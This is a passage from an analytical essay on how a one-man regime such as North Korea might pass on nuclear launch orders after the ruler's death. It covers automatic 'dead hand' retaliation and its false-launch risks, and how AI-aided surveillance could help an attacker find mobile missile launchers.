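The 2022 law also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets this as a warning that killing the leadership would not neutralise the arsenal. The United States and South Korea had rehearsed such decapitation strikes in joint exercises. The law also permits North Korea to fire first if it judges that a fatal attack on important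 strategic targets is coming. Kim could then order a launch before he was killed, provided he had warning and interpreted it correctly.

The law keeps people involved even in a strike launched "automatically". It sets up a command organisation, with members chosen by Kim, to assist him from the decision through to the launch. Analysts disagree about who would act if he were dead. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise the strike. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an article on 38 North, a website about North Korea run by the Stimson Center in Washington, finds nothing in the law to suggest that authority would pass to a successor. It expects that surviving officials would pass on an order written in advance, without reviewing it. That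 fits the published wording better, though Kim could have named someone in secret.

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026. South Korea released a text in May, and a North Korean state website published the document in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that the two versions agree.

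Under Article 89 of North Korea's constitution, as translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, commands the nuclear forces and "may delegate" authority over their use to a state nuclear command body. The article sets no conditions for delegation, names no individual, and has no clause on automatic launch.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the first North Korean mention of delegating nuclear command. At one point it paraphrases the constitutional article as saying that the chairman "should" delegate, a much stronger commitment than the "may" in its side-by-side translation.

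Some news reports mixed up the constitution and the nuclear law. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presented automatic retaliation as part of the new constitution while quoting Article 3 of the nuclear law, in words close to those of 2022. In the same report, Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call". The promise of automatic retaliation is more than three years older than the strikes that killed Khamenei, although the assembly amended the constitution about three weeks after them. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) describes it as highly probable that Article 89 just makes public some wartime plans that have existed for years. It adds that the text released in May probably combined changes from several sessions since 2021, so the sentence on delegation may also be older than the war.

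The revised constitution gives Kim's subordinates no new power over him. Oh points out that it ended the assembly's power to recall him from office. Kim can delegate his nuclear authority, but no state body can legally take it from him.

### Five ways to pass on the order

*Through a Glass*, a November 2022 article in 38 North, describes five models for getting a launch order to the missiles when Kim cannot give it himself, all of which have drawbacks for him.

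In the automatic model, Kim prepares an order in advance, perhaps as a recording, and releases it to his commanders when he fears an attack is about to remove him. In peacetime, warheads and missiles could stay in separate places under separate chains of command, so that no officer has a complete weapon. According to 38 North, this model is the simplest and the closest to the 2022 law. It suits one-man rule, but it gives enemies a powerful reason to attack Kim first and leaves little room to adapt the strike to events. If an attack surprises him, he may never release the order.

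Devolution means naming a line of successors who can command the nuclear forces if Kim cannot. The next in line would need to understand the arsenal and work from a command centre well away from Kim. Lower ranks would have to know beforehand when to obey the successor. This is the only one of the five models designed to leave a political leader who could negotiate an end to the war. But a successor can become Kim's rival and may attract rival courtiers. He might also decide not to retaliate to save his own life.

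Under delegation, Kim makes the decision to launch and lets military commanders choose how to carry it out. He keeps control until late in a crisis, but the timing is very hard to get right. He may die before deciding if he waits too long, or act too early out of fear and lose a chance to end the crisis and survive.

Pre-delegation authorizes the military to launch if it loses contact with Kim. It offers a good chance of retaliation after a decapitation strike, because no message has to get out of the capital. But an officer in a tunnel may be unable to tell whether Kim is dead or a cable has broken. Pre-delegation would also hurt Kim politically, because he would be admitting that someone else is fit to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

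Under a hybrid system, Kim would delegate or pre-delegate authority over short-range weapons to a few elite front-line units but keep personal control of the missiles that can reach Japan, Guam and the United States. He would have fewer officers to worry about. But those units would be where the fighting was most confused, and a decapitation strike could still prevent the launch of the long-range missiles.

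Article 89 does not specify when Kim may hand over his authority, so it could cover either delegation or pre-delegation. Both would require him to rely on his senior commanders, the people he has been most careful not to trust. According to 38 North, he has replaced them far more often than his father or grandfather did.

A ruler with automated forces might prefer to replace the commanders who receive the launch order with machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, but according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), it left the final decision to a duty officer.

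### What outsiders know about practice

These laws are weak evidence of what North Korean officers would do in a war. Myeongguk Cheon, writing when the 2013 law was still in force, could not tell whether North Korea had finished building a nuclear command system or was even building one.

North Korea has held many drills that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. Han thinks they show advanced skill in commanding the forces, checking that orders are genuine and handling nuclear material in wartime. The drills are reasonable evidence that crews can carry out an order when Kim is alive and communications work, but they do not show what the crews would do after his death. Outsiders do not know whether North Korea keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, whether the weapons have electronic locks, or whether anyone holds a sealed order from Kim.

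The Institute for the Study of War argues that the arsenal puts pressure on Kim to delegate launch authority. Mobile launchers hiding in remote areas may lose contact with Pyongyang and never receive an order. South Korea has also prepared precision strikes against the launchers and the leadership. The institute says the option to delegate is probably necessary but not sufficient to solve the problem, and that it is unclear whether Kim would be willing to use it.

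The law is weak evidence of Kim's real plans for two further reasons. As Davenport notes, North Korea's legislature is largely symbolic and would be unlikely to stop him changing his nuclear policy. He also gains from announcing automatic retaliation whether or not he has arranged it, because an attacker cannot easily check. But the announcement may not deter attackers who doubt that the arrangement would work under bombardment. In that case, according to 38 North, Kim would be under pressure to use his weapons early in a crisis, for fear of losing them.

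### The people an arsenal needs

Launching is only a small part of the work. Someone has to make the nuclear material, look after the warheads, guard the sites, and keep the missiles, radios and radars working.

| Work | What current systems can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Producing plutonium and enriched uranium | Run centrifuges and reactors within set limits, and detect faults | Mining, chemical processing, repairs and moving spent fuel |
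| Maintaining warheads | Track their condition and predict ageing | Opening them, inspecting them and replacing parts |
| Preparing and launching missiles | Calculate targets, check codes and guide the missile | Loading, repairs and most driving off-road; deciding to launch, unless the ruler automates that too |
| Guarding weapons and material | Watch fences, recognise faces and fly armed patrols | Dealing with unexpected intruders, and guarding against insiders |
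| Communications | Relay and authenticate orders | Repairing equipment and installing new codes |
| Early warning | Detect launches and plot where missiles are heading | Repairing sensors and judging whether an alarm is real |

Communications were among the first of these tasks to be automated. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* mentions an American system for transmitting launch messages, which began operating in 1968. Enrichment is also largely automatic while it runs smoothly, because computers control the centrifuges.

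Warhead maintenance is harder to automate. Robots work best when they repeat the same movements on identical objects, but a small arsenal has few warheads, perhaps of several designs. The warheads also contain high explosives as well as radioactive metal. Some designs use tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion and decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so somebody has to replace it periodically. Machines already handle very radioactive material, but a technician usually controls them.

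The number of people involved in building and operating nuclear weapons varies widely. The American agency that builds and maintains warheads depends on tens of thousands of employees, most of them contractors. South Africa's small programme had about 300 people in weapons work near its end, not counting those who enriched the uranium. About 90 American officers are on duty at any time to launch 400 missiles from silos, while a single British missile submarine sails with about 130 people. A ruler who wanted as few helpers as possible would probably choose land-based missiles, even though submarines are harder for an enemy to find.

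A missile crew can stop a launch by refusing the order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force discharged him. A dictator would punish such a question more harshly, but fear does not guarantee obedience once the dictator is dead or clearly about to fall. Launch crews are therefore the subordinates he would most want to replace with machines.

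Technicians know where the weapons are and how they fail, so they could quietly sabotage them or tell an enemy where to aim. If they only stopped work, the arsenal might not suffer for months. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, gave his photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. If one worker in a thousand turned to spying each year, the chance of at least one new spy in any given year would be 86 percent with 2,000 workers and about 5 percent with 50. Partial automation would therefore help the ruler keep secrets even while he still needed some workers.

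The weak institutions that make it hard for personalist rulers to build a bomb could also make it hard to look after one. Narang and Sagan worry that such rulers may lack the resources to manage their weapons safely. AI could help, but the ruler could not check the software himself. He would have to trust the people who wrote it, or another AI system that checked it.

If a ruler had the robots that Davidson and colleagues imagine, able to do everything a soldier can, he might need very few human staff. Even then, he would need machines that could mine, repair and improvise as well as fight. Drones that can suppress a protest need far fewer abilities, so he could well have automated forces many years before he had an arsenal that needed no human staff.

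### A regime without a successor

The regimes in Venezuela and Iran outlasted their leaders, but a one-person regime may end with its ruler because its officials get all their authority from him.

A sole ruler is a more tempting target than an ordinary dictator because killing him is more likely to end the regime. Suppose a foreign government would accept 10,000 expected deaths to be rid of a hostile regime. If killing an ordinary dictator has a 20 percent chance of ending the regime, the government would accept 2,000 expected deaths for the attempt, so a 0.2 percent chance of losing a million people is enough to deter it. If killing a sole ruler has an 80 percent chance of ending the regime, the government would accept 8,000 expected deaths, and deterring it takes a 0.8 percent chance. The sole ruler therefore needs retaliation to be four times as likely, but he has nobody to carry it out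 after his death.

A successor does not always make retaliation more likely, because he can bargain. An attacker could promise him his life, and even the presidency, if he did not launch the missiles. Delcy Rodríguez, for example, has kept her office by making concessions to Washington. If the regime has no heir, the attacker has nobody to bargain with. But an heir might still choose revenge, whereas nobody would retaliate if there were no heir, no pre-delegation and no machine to give the order.

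Illness could have the same effect as an attack. When Stalin had a stroke in March 1953, his guards were afraid to enter his room without a summons, and he lay there for hours before anyone found him. His colleagues then took over a country that already had nuclear weapons. A sole ruler has no colleagues to take over, and a foreign government that learned of his illness first might see an opportunity to intervene.

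A dictator could name an heir, but the heir might try to replace him. Kim Jong Un had his powerful uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in 2013, and his half-brother died in a 2017 nerve-agent attack in Malaysia that the United States and South Korea blamed on North Korea. South Korean intelligence regards Kim's young daughter as his likely successor. A child is less of a threat to a ruler than a general, but she could hardly direct a nuclear war. Keeping the heir secret would be safer for the ruler, but crews might not obey someone they had never heard of, and a successor cannot deter enemies who do not know about the arrangement.

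The North Korean constitution's articles on Kim's office do not designate any of his commission's vice-chairmen to take over if he dies. The Supreme People's Assembly elects the chairman, and two-thirds of its deputies must be present for it to meet. It has 687 seats, so at least 458 deputies would have to gather during a war to elect a replacement. In practice, the party, Kim's family and the generals would probably choose his successor among themselves.

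### Orders that outlive the ruler

Automated forces might not need a successor to command them after the ruler's death. He could program them in advance to hold the borders, put down revolts and strike back at whoever killed him. Soldiers might give up on hearing that he was dead, but the machines would keep following their instructions. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that automated launch could make a nuclear threat more believable because people would have less control over whether to carry it out.

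This would protect the ruler for a while. An attacker who killed him would still have to defeat his drones, and could not rely on a deal with his generals to shorten the fight. The machines could keep following simple orders, such as shooting at any aircraft that crosses the border, for as long as they had power and ammunition. After that they would need spare parts and repairs. A patient enemy could withdraw, impose a blockade and wait, while the people who knew how to service the machines decided whether to continue.

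Simple orders would not be enough to run a country for long, because the ruler cannot foresee every ceasefire offer, famine, or neighbouring army that arrives with food. A system that could handle such events would in effect be his successor, even if it was designed only to do what he would have wanted. He would have to trust it while he was alive, as he would a human heir, because a system that can govern without him might also be able to remove him.

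He would also have to decide whether the machines should accept new orders after his death. If they accept orders from anyone who has his codes, someone could seize the state by stealing the codes, and the people closest to him would have the best chance of doing it. If they accept no new orders, nobody could correct a mistake or surrender.

An attacker who captured the ruler alive could force him to order the machines to stop. He could guard against this by telling them to ignore anything he says in captivity, but they would then have to determine whether he was free. If they wrongly classified him as a prisoner, he would lose control of his army.

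## Does automatic retaliation make the ruler safer?

Automatic retaliation, sometimes called a dead hand, launches nuclear weapons or releases the authority to launch them if an attack destroys the leadership. It could make killing a sole ruler far more dangerous, because retaliation would no longer depend on anyone obeying him after his death. It could also start a nuclear war by mistake, which the ruler would probably not survive. It would make him safer only if the system hardly ever went wrong and his enemies believed it would work.

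### A reply that nobody can call off

A threat to avenge a dead leader is hard to believe because revenge cannot help him. The American strategist Herman Kahn similarly argued, in a passage reproduced in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), that a president whose anger had cooled would see that he could not undo the damage and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation. A machine that launches by itself removes the chance to reconsider.

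In 1960, Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, the "Doomsday Machine", in a chapter that *Air Force Magazine* later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). In his hypothetical, the United States could, for $10 billion, bury a device able to destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be killing himself and his whole population.

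Kahn meant this as a warning. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable, and the machine fails badly on control. A single failure would kill everyone, and nobody could stop it. He also doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. That objection is weak for a one-person regime, because the ruler would be buying the power for himself.

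A dictator with a few dozen warheads could not destroy the world, but he could build something closer to what Kahn called a "Homicide Pact Machine", which would automatically destroy both sides after an attack. Kahn thought such a machine had many of the same drawbacks as one that could destroy the world, in a milder form.

### What the Soviet Union built

The nearest real example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes it based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio bunker part of the code that unlocks the missiles. If the bunker's instruments then detected nuclear explosions nearby and lost contact with the General Staff, the equipment would put together a launch order and transmit it to special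 rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which could fire without their local crews.

The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984. American intelligence saw two missiles take off 40 minutes apart. The first was a communications rocket, which relayed the launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan.

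Experts disagree about how much the system left for people to do. According to Blair, a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest was completely automatic. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says outsiders don't know how much freedom the operators had, but that the system never ran in a fully automatic mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

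Podvig has the better evidence. His *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 Soviet document in which the head of the party's Military Industry Department complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". He would hardly have written this if the Soviet Union had tested such a system the year before. The proposal included telling the adversary about the system.

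Officials have revealed little since. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty. According to unconfirmed accounts, it uses artificial intelligence.

Perimeter made it less dangerous for a Soviet leader to wait. If he received a doubtful warning of attack, he could authorise the backup command post and see whether any bombs fell, rather than fire at once for fear of losing his ability to retaliate.

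Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of its four missile submarines. The letters all give the same instructions, and each submarine carries its own in a safe. The commander opens it only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government. The letter may order him to retaliate, order him not to, or leave the choice to him. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

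British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" telling submarine crews what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. The letters deter because an enemy cannot know what they contain, so a prime minister could secretly decide against retaliation and lose no protection. An enemy is also unlikely to find the submarine, so a crew that hears nothing from London can keep listening for days before opening the safe that holds the letter. But the system depends on the crew carrying out a dead leader's wishes, and a dictator who distrusts his officers would be reluctant to count on that.

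### Would automation make the threat more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their reasoning has five steps.

1. Nuclear threats often fail because carrying them out would be irrational or too costly.
2. A computer launches according to its rules, whatever the cost, unless somebody has programmed it to consider the cost.
3. A leader who hands the decision to a computer therefore has less power to back down.
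4. Opponents who know this will think a launch more likely.
5. Some of them will then give way.

The second step fits a simple set of rules better than a complex AI model, whose decisions even its owner might not be able to predict. The third step holds only if the leader cannot switch the system off.

To test the last two, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British citizens in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of parliament. Everyone read a story in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to attack its troops with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would decide whether to carry out a nuclear threat, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In the first survey, people who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed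 defying the threat, compared with 11 percent of those who read the other version.

The members of parliament were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not think Russia was more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. The group was also small, so nine points represents only about ten people.

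These results probably understate how much a dead hand could help a sole ruler, because the survey described a conquest rather than the killing of a ruler. A living ruler's threat to resist an invasion is already fairly believable, so automation would help him most when he is dead and has no one to retaliate for him. The results probably also overstate how easily he could get this benefit, because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, and a dictator's real opponents would seldom have such confirmation.

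### A machine that outsiders cannot inspect

No ruler would show his enemies the code of his automatic launch system, since they might find a weakness in it. They would also know that he could claim to have a system without building one, and so avoid the cost and the risk of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz think such a claim would be more convincing from an autocrat known to distrust his army.

Even a slight suspicion that a dead hand exists may be enough to deter an attack. In the earlier example, a 0.8 percent chance of losing a million people was enough to deter an attack on a sole ruler. An attacker who sees a 1 percent chance that a dead hand exists, and an 80 percent chance that it would work if it did, already puts the risk at 0.8 percent. A ruler facing such a cautious opponent could get much of the protection by bluffing. Building a real dead hand would matter more against a government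 with much more to gain from his death.

Opponents might also suspect a hidden off switch, since the ruler would want a way to stop a false launch. While he is alive, the switch weakens any attempt at blackmail, because his opponents can expect him to use it at the last moment. It matters much less once he is dead, if nobody else knows the code. Raiders who took him alive, as the Americans took Maduro, might be able to force him to use it.

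Goldstein and Salib describe a version designed to launch unless someone cancels it at regular intervals with a cryptographic code. Cutting the ruler's communications would trigger a launch, so an attacker would need to keep him alive and cooperative. The drawback is that the system would also launch if he missed a message when there was no attack.

An enemy that knows what triggers an automatic retaliation system can try to avoid triggering it. Nuclear explosions were one of the conditions for the Soviet Perimeter system, so a helicopter raid on a palace would not have set it off. A sole ruler has more reason to fear such a raid than a surprise nuclear attack. To deter a raid with an automatic system, he would have to drop the nuclear-explosion condition, which did the most to protect the Soviet Union from a false launch. He could keep his own conditions secret so that enemies couldn't plan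 around them, but then those conditions wouldn't deter anyone.

An enemy could also trigger the machine deliberately. A country that wanted the United States and the dictator to destroy each other could fake the signs of an American attack. If the machine had a fixed list of targets, a country that wasn't on the list could kill the dictator, and the missiles would be launched at someone else.

### How often would it launch by mistake?

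Suppose a dead hand has a 1 percent chance each year of launching when nobody has attacked. The chance of at least one false launch in 30 years of rule is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent

If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the result is about 3 percent. Both rates are assumptions, because no state is known to have run a fully automatic launch system from which to measure them.

A system would not have to be very unreliable to have a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake each year. If serious false alarms occurred once every five years on average and the system accepted one in 20 of them as real, the yearly rate would be 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 percent. To lower the rate to 0.1 percent, the system would have to reject 199 out of 200 false alarms.

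Serious false alarms happen. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated that the United States had launched several missiles, and computers passed the alarm up the chain of command. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found no fault in the equipment, but satellite pictures did not confirm a launch. He thought an American attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported the alert as false. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

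Podvig thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger of that night in 1983. Other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and Soviet procedure normally called for waiting until bombs had exploded before retaliating. A machine that waited for explosions would not have launched either, but one programmed to launch on satellite warning alone would have.

Other Soviet mistakes show how much human judgement helped to stop false alarms. In January 1978 a radar commander ran a training exercise without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese attack appeared at command centres as a real one. An army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. A few years earlier, a technical fault had sent a combat alert order to about 30 missile command centres. Officers at all but one realised that the order was a mistake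 and did not carry it out, but automated centres might all have obeyed it.

Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. That standard is much harder to meet with a machine that must recognise any kind of attack on one man.

For the ruler, the machine is worthwhile if it prevents more attacks than it causes false launches. If he faces a 2 percent chance each year of a fatal foreign attack and the machine halves it, his risk falls by one percentage point. A 1 percent annual chance of a false launch cancels that gain. At 0.1 percent he keeps most of that gain, but millions of other people bear a new risk for his benefit. When Kahn asked people to choose between two forces, most preferred one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack over one that no attack could disable but that had a 1 percent risk of starting an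 accidental war.

The ruler could reduce the risk by turning the machine on only in a crisis. If it ran for one month a year with the same monthly risk, a yearly risk of 1 percent would fall to about 0.08 percent, or 2.5 percent over 30 years. But false alarms are more convincing in a crisis, and a raid might kill him while the machine is off.

### When the ruler dies in bed

A one-person regime would face false alarms that the Soviet Union did not, because the ruler's silence alone would count as the loss of the leadership. Perimeter's operators had to establish that both the leadership and the central command post were gone, and one leader's death could not meet that condition. Three Soviet leaders died of illness between November 1982 and March 1985 without any danger that the missiles would launch.

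An automatic retaliation system could launch falsely if it misclassified the ruler's natural death as murder. Roughly four in ten American men who reach 50 die before they are 80. If a ruler has the same chance of dying naturally during a 30-year reign, and the system misclassifies one natural death in 20, that adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of a false launch. For a system with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of false launch from other causes, the 30-year risk would rise from about 3 percent to about 5 percent.

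The ruler could have a doctor confirm a natural death to the retaliation system, but the doctor could then poison him and report a heart attack. Medical sensors would remove the need to trust one person's word, but somebody would have to maintain them, and they would not reliably distinguish some poisons from disease.

If the retaliation system launches when the ruler stops sending regular messages, it could launch while he is still alive. A stroke might leave him unable to send a message, and an earthquake or a failed transmitter could stop one from getting through. Having to send a message every few hours would leave him little time to sleep, but if one were due only every two weeks, an enemy who killed him could have up to two weeks to hunt for the missiles before they launched.

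A palace coup is even harder to handle. Rivals who killed the ruler would leave much the same evidence as foreign commandos, so the machine might destroy a city in a country that had no part in the killing. The ruler may welcome this risk, because plotters who expected his murder to start a nuclear war would have a strong reason not to kill him. However, the technicians who service the machine could disable it before a coup, which would make them a serious threat to him.

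### Would outsiders leave him alone or strike first?

A dead hand makes attacking the ruler less attractive, but it also makes leaving his arsenal alone more dangerous. Suppose the system has a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly launching a missile that would kill a million people in a neighbouring country. By waiting, that country can expect to lose 10,000 people a year. Suppose also that a strike would remove the arsenal for good, but has a 5 percent chance of failing and causing the same million deaths. The expected toll of the strike is 50,000 deaths, which waiting would exceed after five years. If the yearly chance of a wrongful launch were 0.1 percent, it would take 50 years.

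The neighbours would have to guess the rate, and fear might lead them to guess high. Kahn thought many people would find a doomsday machine more provocative than anything else short of an attack. He also warned against forces that look "trigger-happy", because he expected the Soviet Union to strike first if it thought an American attack was coming. War games give some evidence of the temptation to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which groups of officers, officials and academics played through a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack.

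Outsiders might instead try to prevent false alarms, for instance by announcing their missile tests, but this does not always work. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had given notice, but the radar operators had probably never received it. If an automatic system is designed to hold fire when it receives such a notice, attackers could also forge one before a real strike.

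A dead hand would probably deter a cautious government that is unsure where the ruler's weapons are. It would be much less likely to deter a government that fears an accident and thinks it can destroy all the weapons first.

### North Korea's plans for military AI

North Korea promised an automatic nuclear strike in its 2022 law. *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (Vu, 2026) reports that a Workers' Party congress has since called for every service, including the one that operates the strategic missiles, to modernise with AI. Vu also discusses weapons that would retaliate on their own after losing contact with the leadership, but as a possibility rather than an announced plan.

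North Korea is short of the chips and electricity that large AI systems need. Export controls limit its supply of advanced chips despite some smuggling, and in 2024 it generated only 4.2 percent as much electricity as South Korea. It may get battlefield data from Russia, but the war in Ukraine has been fought mostly on land, so the nuclear forces would have to train their systems on simulations. Vu warns that AI trained this way might mistake a temporary loss of communications for a decapitation strike. Enemies could also bomb the few large data centres that the systems would depend on.

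These shortages would not prevent North Korea from building a crude dead hand. Soviet engineers built Perimeter with the electronics of the 1970s and 1980s, and a timer that launches after a missed message needs very little computing. The system would need good sensors and data to tell a real attack from a broken cable. A poor state could therefore build a machine that launches automatically long before it could build one that rarely launches by mistake.

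### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear states have promised to leave launch decisions to people. Shanahan (2025) lists the main statements in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the United Nations that they would keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, without mentioning AI. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. These promises cover four of the nine nuclear states, and the agreement with China is not binding.

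Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear states to keep these weapons under human control, at a conference that all nine nuclear states boycotted. Schwartz and Horowitz propose banning automated launch by treaty and imposing economic sanctions on states that develop it, though they admit that checking compliance might be impossible.

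Kimball (2026) notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the principle of human control also has no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. A dictator could claim to respect it because he had personally switched the machine on, even if it launched years later, after his death.

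## Could AI help an attacker find and destroy a small arsenal?

AI could probably help an attacker destroy most of a small arsenal, but an attacker that misses one warhead out of 60 may still lose a city. The attacker would have to destroy very nearly every weapon, more or less at once, with methods it had never tried together in a real war.

### Silos

Anyone can find a missile silo in satellite photographs, so it survives an attack only if the incoming warheads miss. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that warheads now seldom miss. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their own summary of the article, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent today. (Inside Science, reporting on the work before publication,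 gave 80 percent.)

A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much. Let *R* be the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and *C* the distance from the aiming point within which half of the warheads land. The chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.5ˣ, where x = (*R* ÷ *C*)²

If *R* and *C* are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If better guidance halves *C*, the chance rises to 94 percent. Raising the chance from 9 to 90 percent takes roughly a fivefold improvement in accuracy, if nothing else changes.

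If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads have a 99 percent chance. An attacker that aimed 400 warheads at 200 silos could expect two silos to survive. Attacking 20 silos the same way would take only 40 warheads. Lieber and Press add that some targets can now be destroyed with a smaller nuclear weapon or a conventional one, which would greatly reduce civilian deaths. Silos would therefore give a new nuclear dictator little protection unless he was prepared to launch on warning.

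### Following a mobile launcher

A mobile launcher is a soft target, and an explosion some distance away can wreck it. The attacker's difficulty is knowing where it is. To destroy one, an attacker has to:

1. know which bases and tunnels the launchers use;
2. notice one leaving;
3. distinguish it from other lorries;
4. keep following it;
5. send its position to a weapon;
6. hit it before it has moved too far.

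If each step works 95 percent of the time, the whole sequence works 74 percent of the time. Each step has to work about 99.8 percent of the time for the whole sequence to work 99 percent of the time.

North Korea's terrain both helps and hinders an attacker. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the missile bases as small and rudimentary, mostly in mountains and often in narrow dead-end valleys, with the launchers and warheads underground. Satellites cannot see into the tunnels, but a dead-end valley has few exits to watch, and bombing the road or the tunnel mouth might trap the launchers inside.

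Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at their home bases in peacetime. An attacker could destroy them there by surprise, without having to track them. A ruler who feared such an attack would have to keep some launchers on the road at all times, which wears out the vehicles and exposes the warheads to accidents and theft.

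Ordinary satellite cameras are poor at following the launchers once they have left their bases, because the cameras need daylight and clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that land areas have both in only about 30 percent of hours. They checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours.

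Radar works at night and through cloud. One type, synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed picture. The picture shows parked vehicles well but blurs moving ones. A second type detects moving vehicles by the slight change in the frequency of their echoes, but loses them when they stop. A Canadian satellite, RADARSAT-2, has used this method to detect cars travelling as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. An attacker needs both methods to follow a launcher that drives, parks and drives again.

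It also needs many satellites, because a satellite in low orbit passes over a given place quickly. A 2007 study by the Congressional Budget Office, which Fetter and Sankaran summarise, considered 21 large radar satellites that would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. They could have taken one-metre-resolution images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have required 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

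Radar satellites have since become much smaller. The Finnish company ICEYE builds ones that weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million and can show details as small as 25 centimetres, but each scans only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so a country that wants to scan all of Russia would not save much by using them.

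Radar satellites are better value against a small country. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, less than a hundredth of Russia's area, so the attacker mainly needs to have some satellite overhead at all times. Many small satellites do this better than a few large ones. Lieber and Press's work on North Korea suggests that a moderate number of radar satellites could watch most of the likely launcher areas almost continuously. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could cover the whole Earth persistently. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, according to Pimpale.

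Even short gaps in coverage add up. Suppose there is one gap every half hour, and each time the attacker has a 1 percent chance of losing the launcher among other traffic. After a day, the attacker would have a 62 percent chance of still following it. Out of 60 launchers, the attacker would have lost about 23 and would have to find them again.

Past hunts for mobile launchers have gone badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied commanders diverted hundreds of air sorties to look for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, an effort Breaking Defense describes as largely fruitless. Lieber and Press argue that the United States now has far better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can get the data to commanders much faster. The June 2025 war suggests they are right about the improvement. Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in 12 days, but its aircraft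 could fly over Iran almost freely, and Iran was still firing missiles in the last hours before the ceasefire.

### Hitting it

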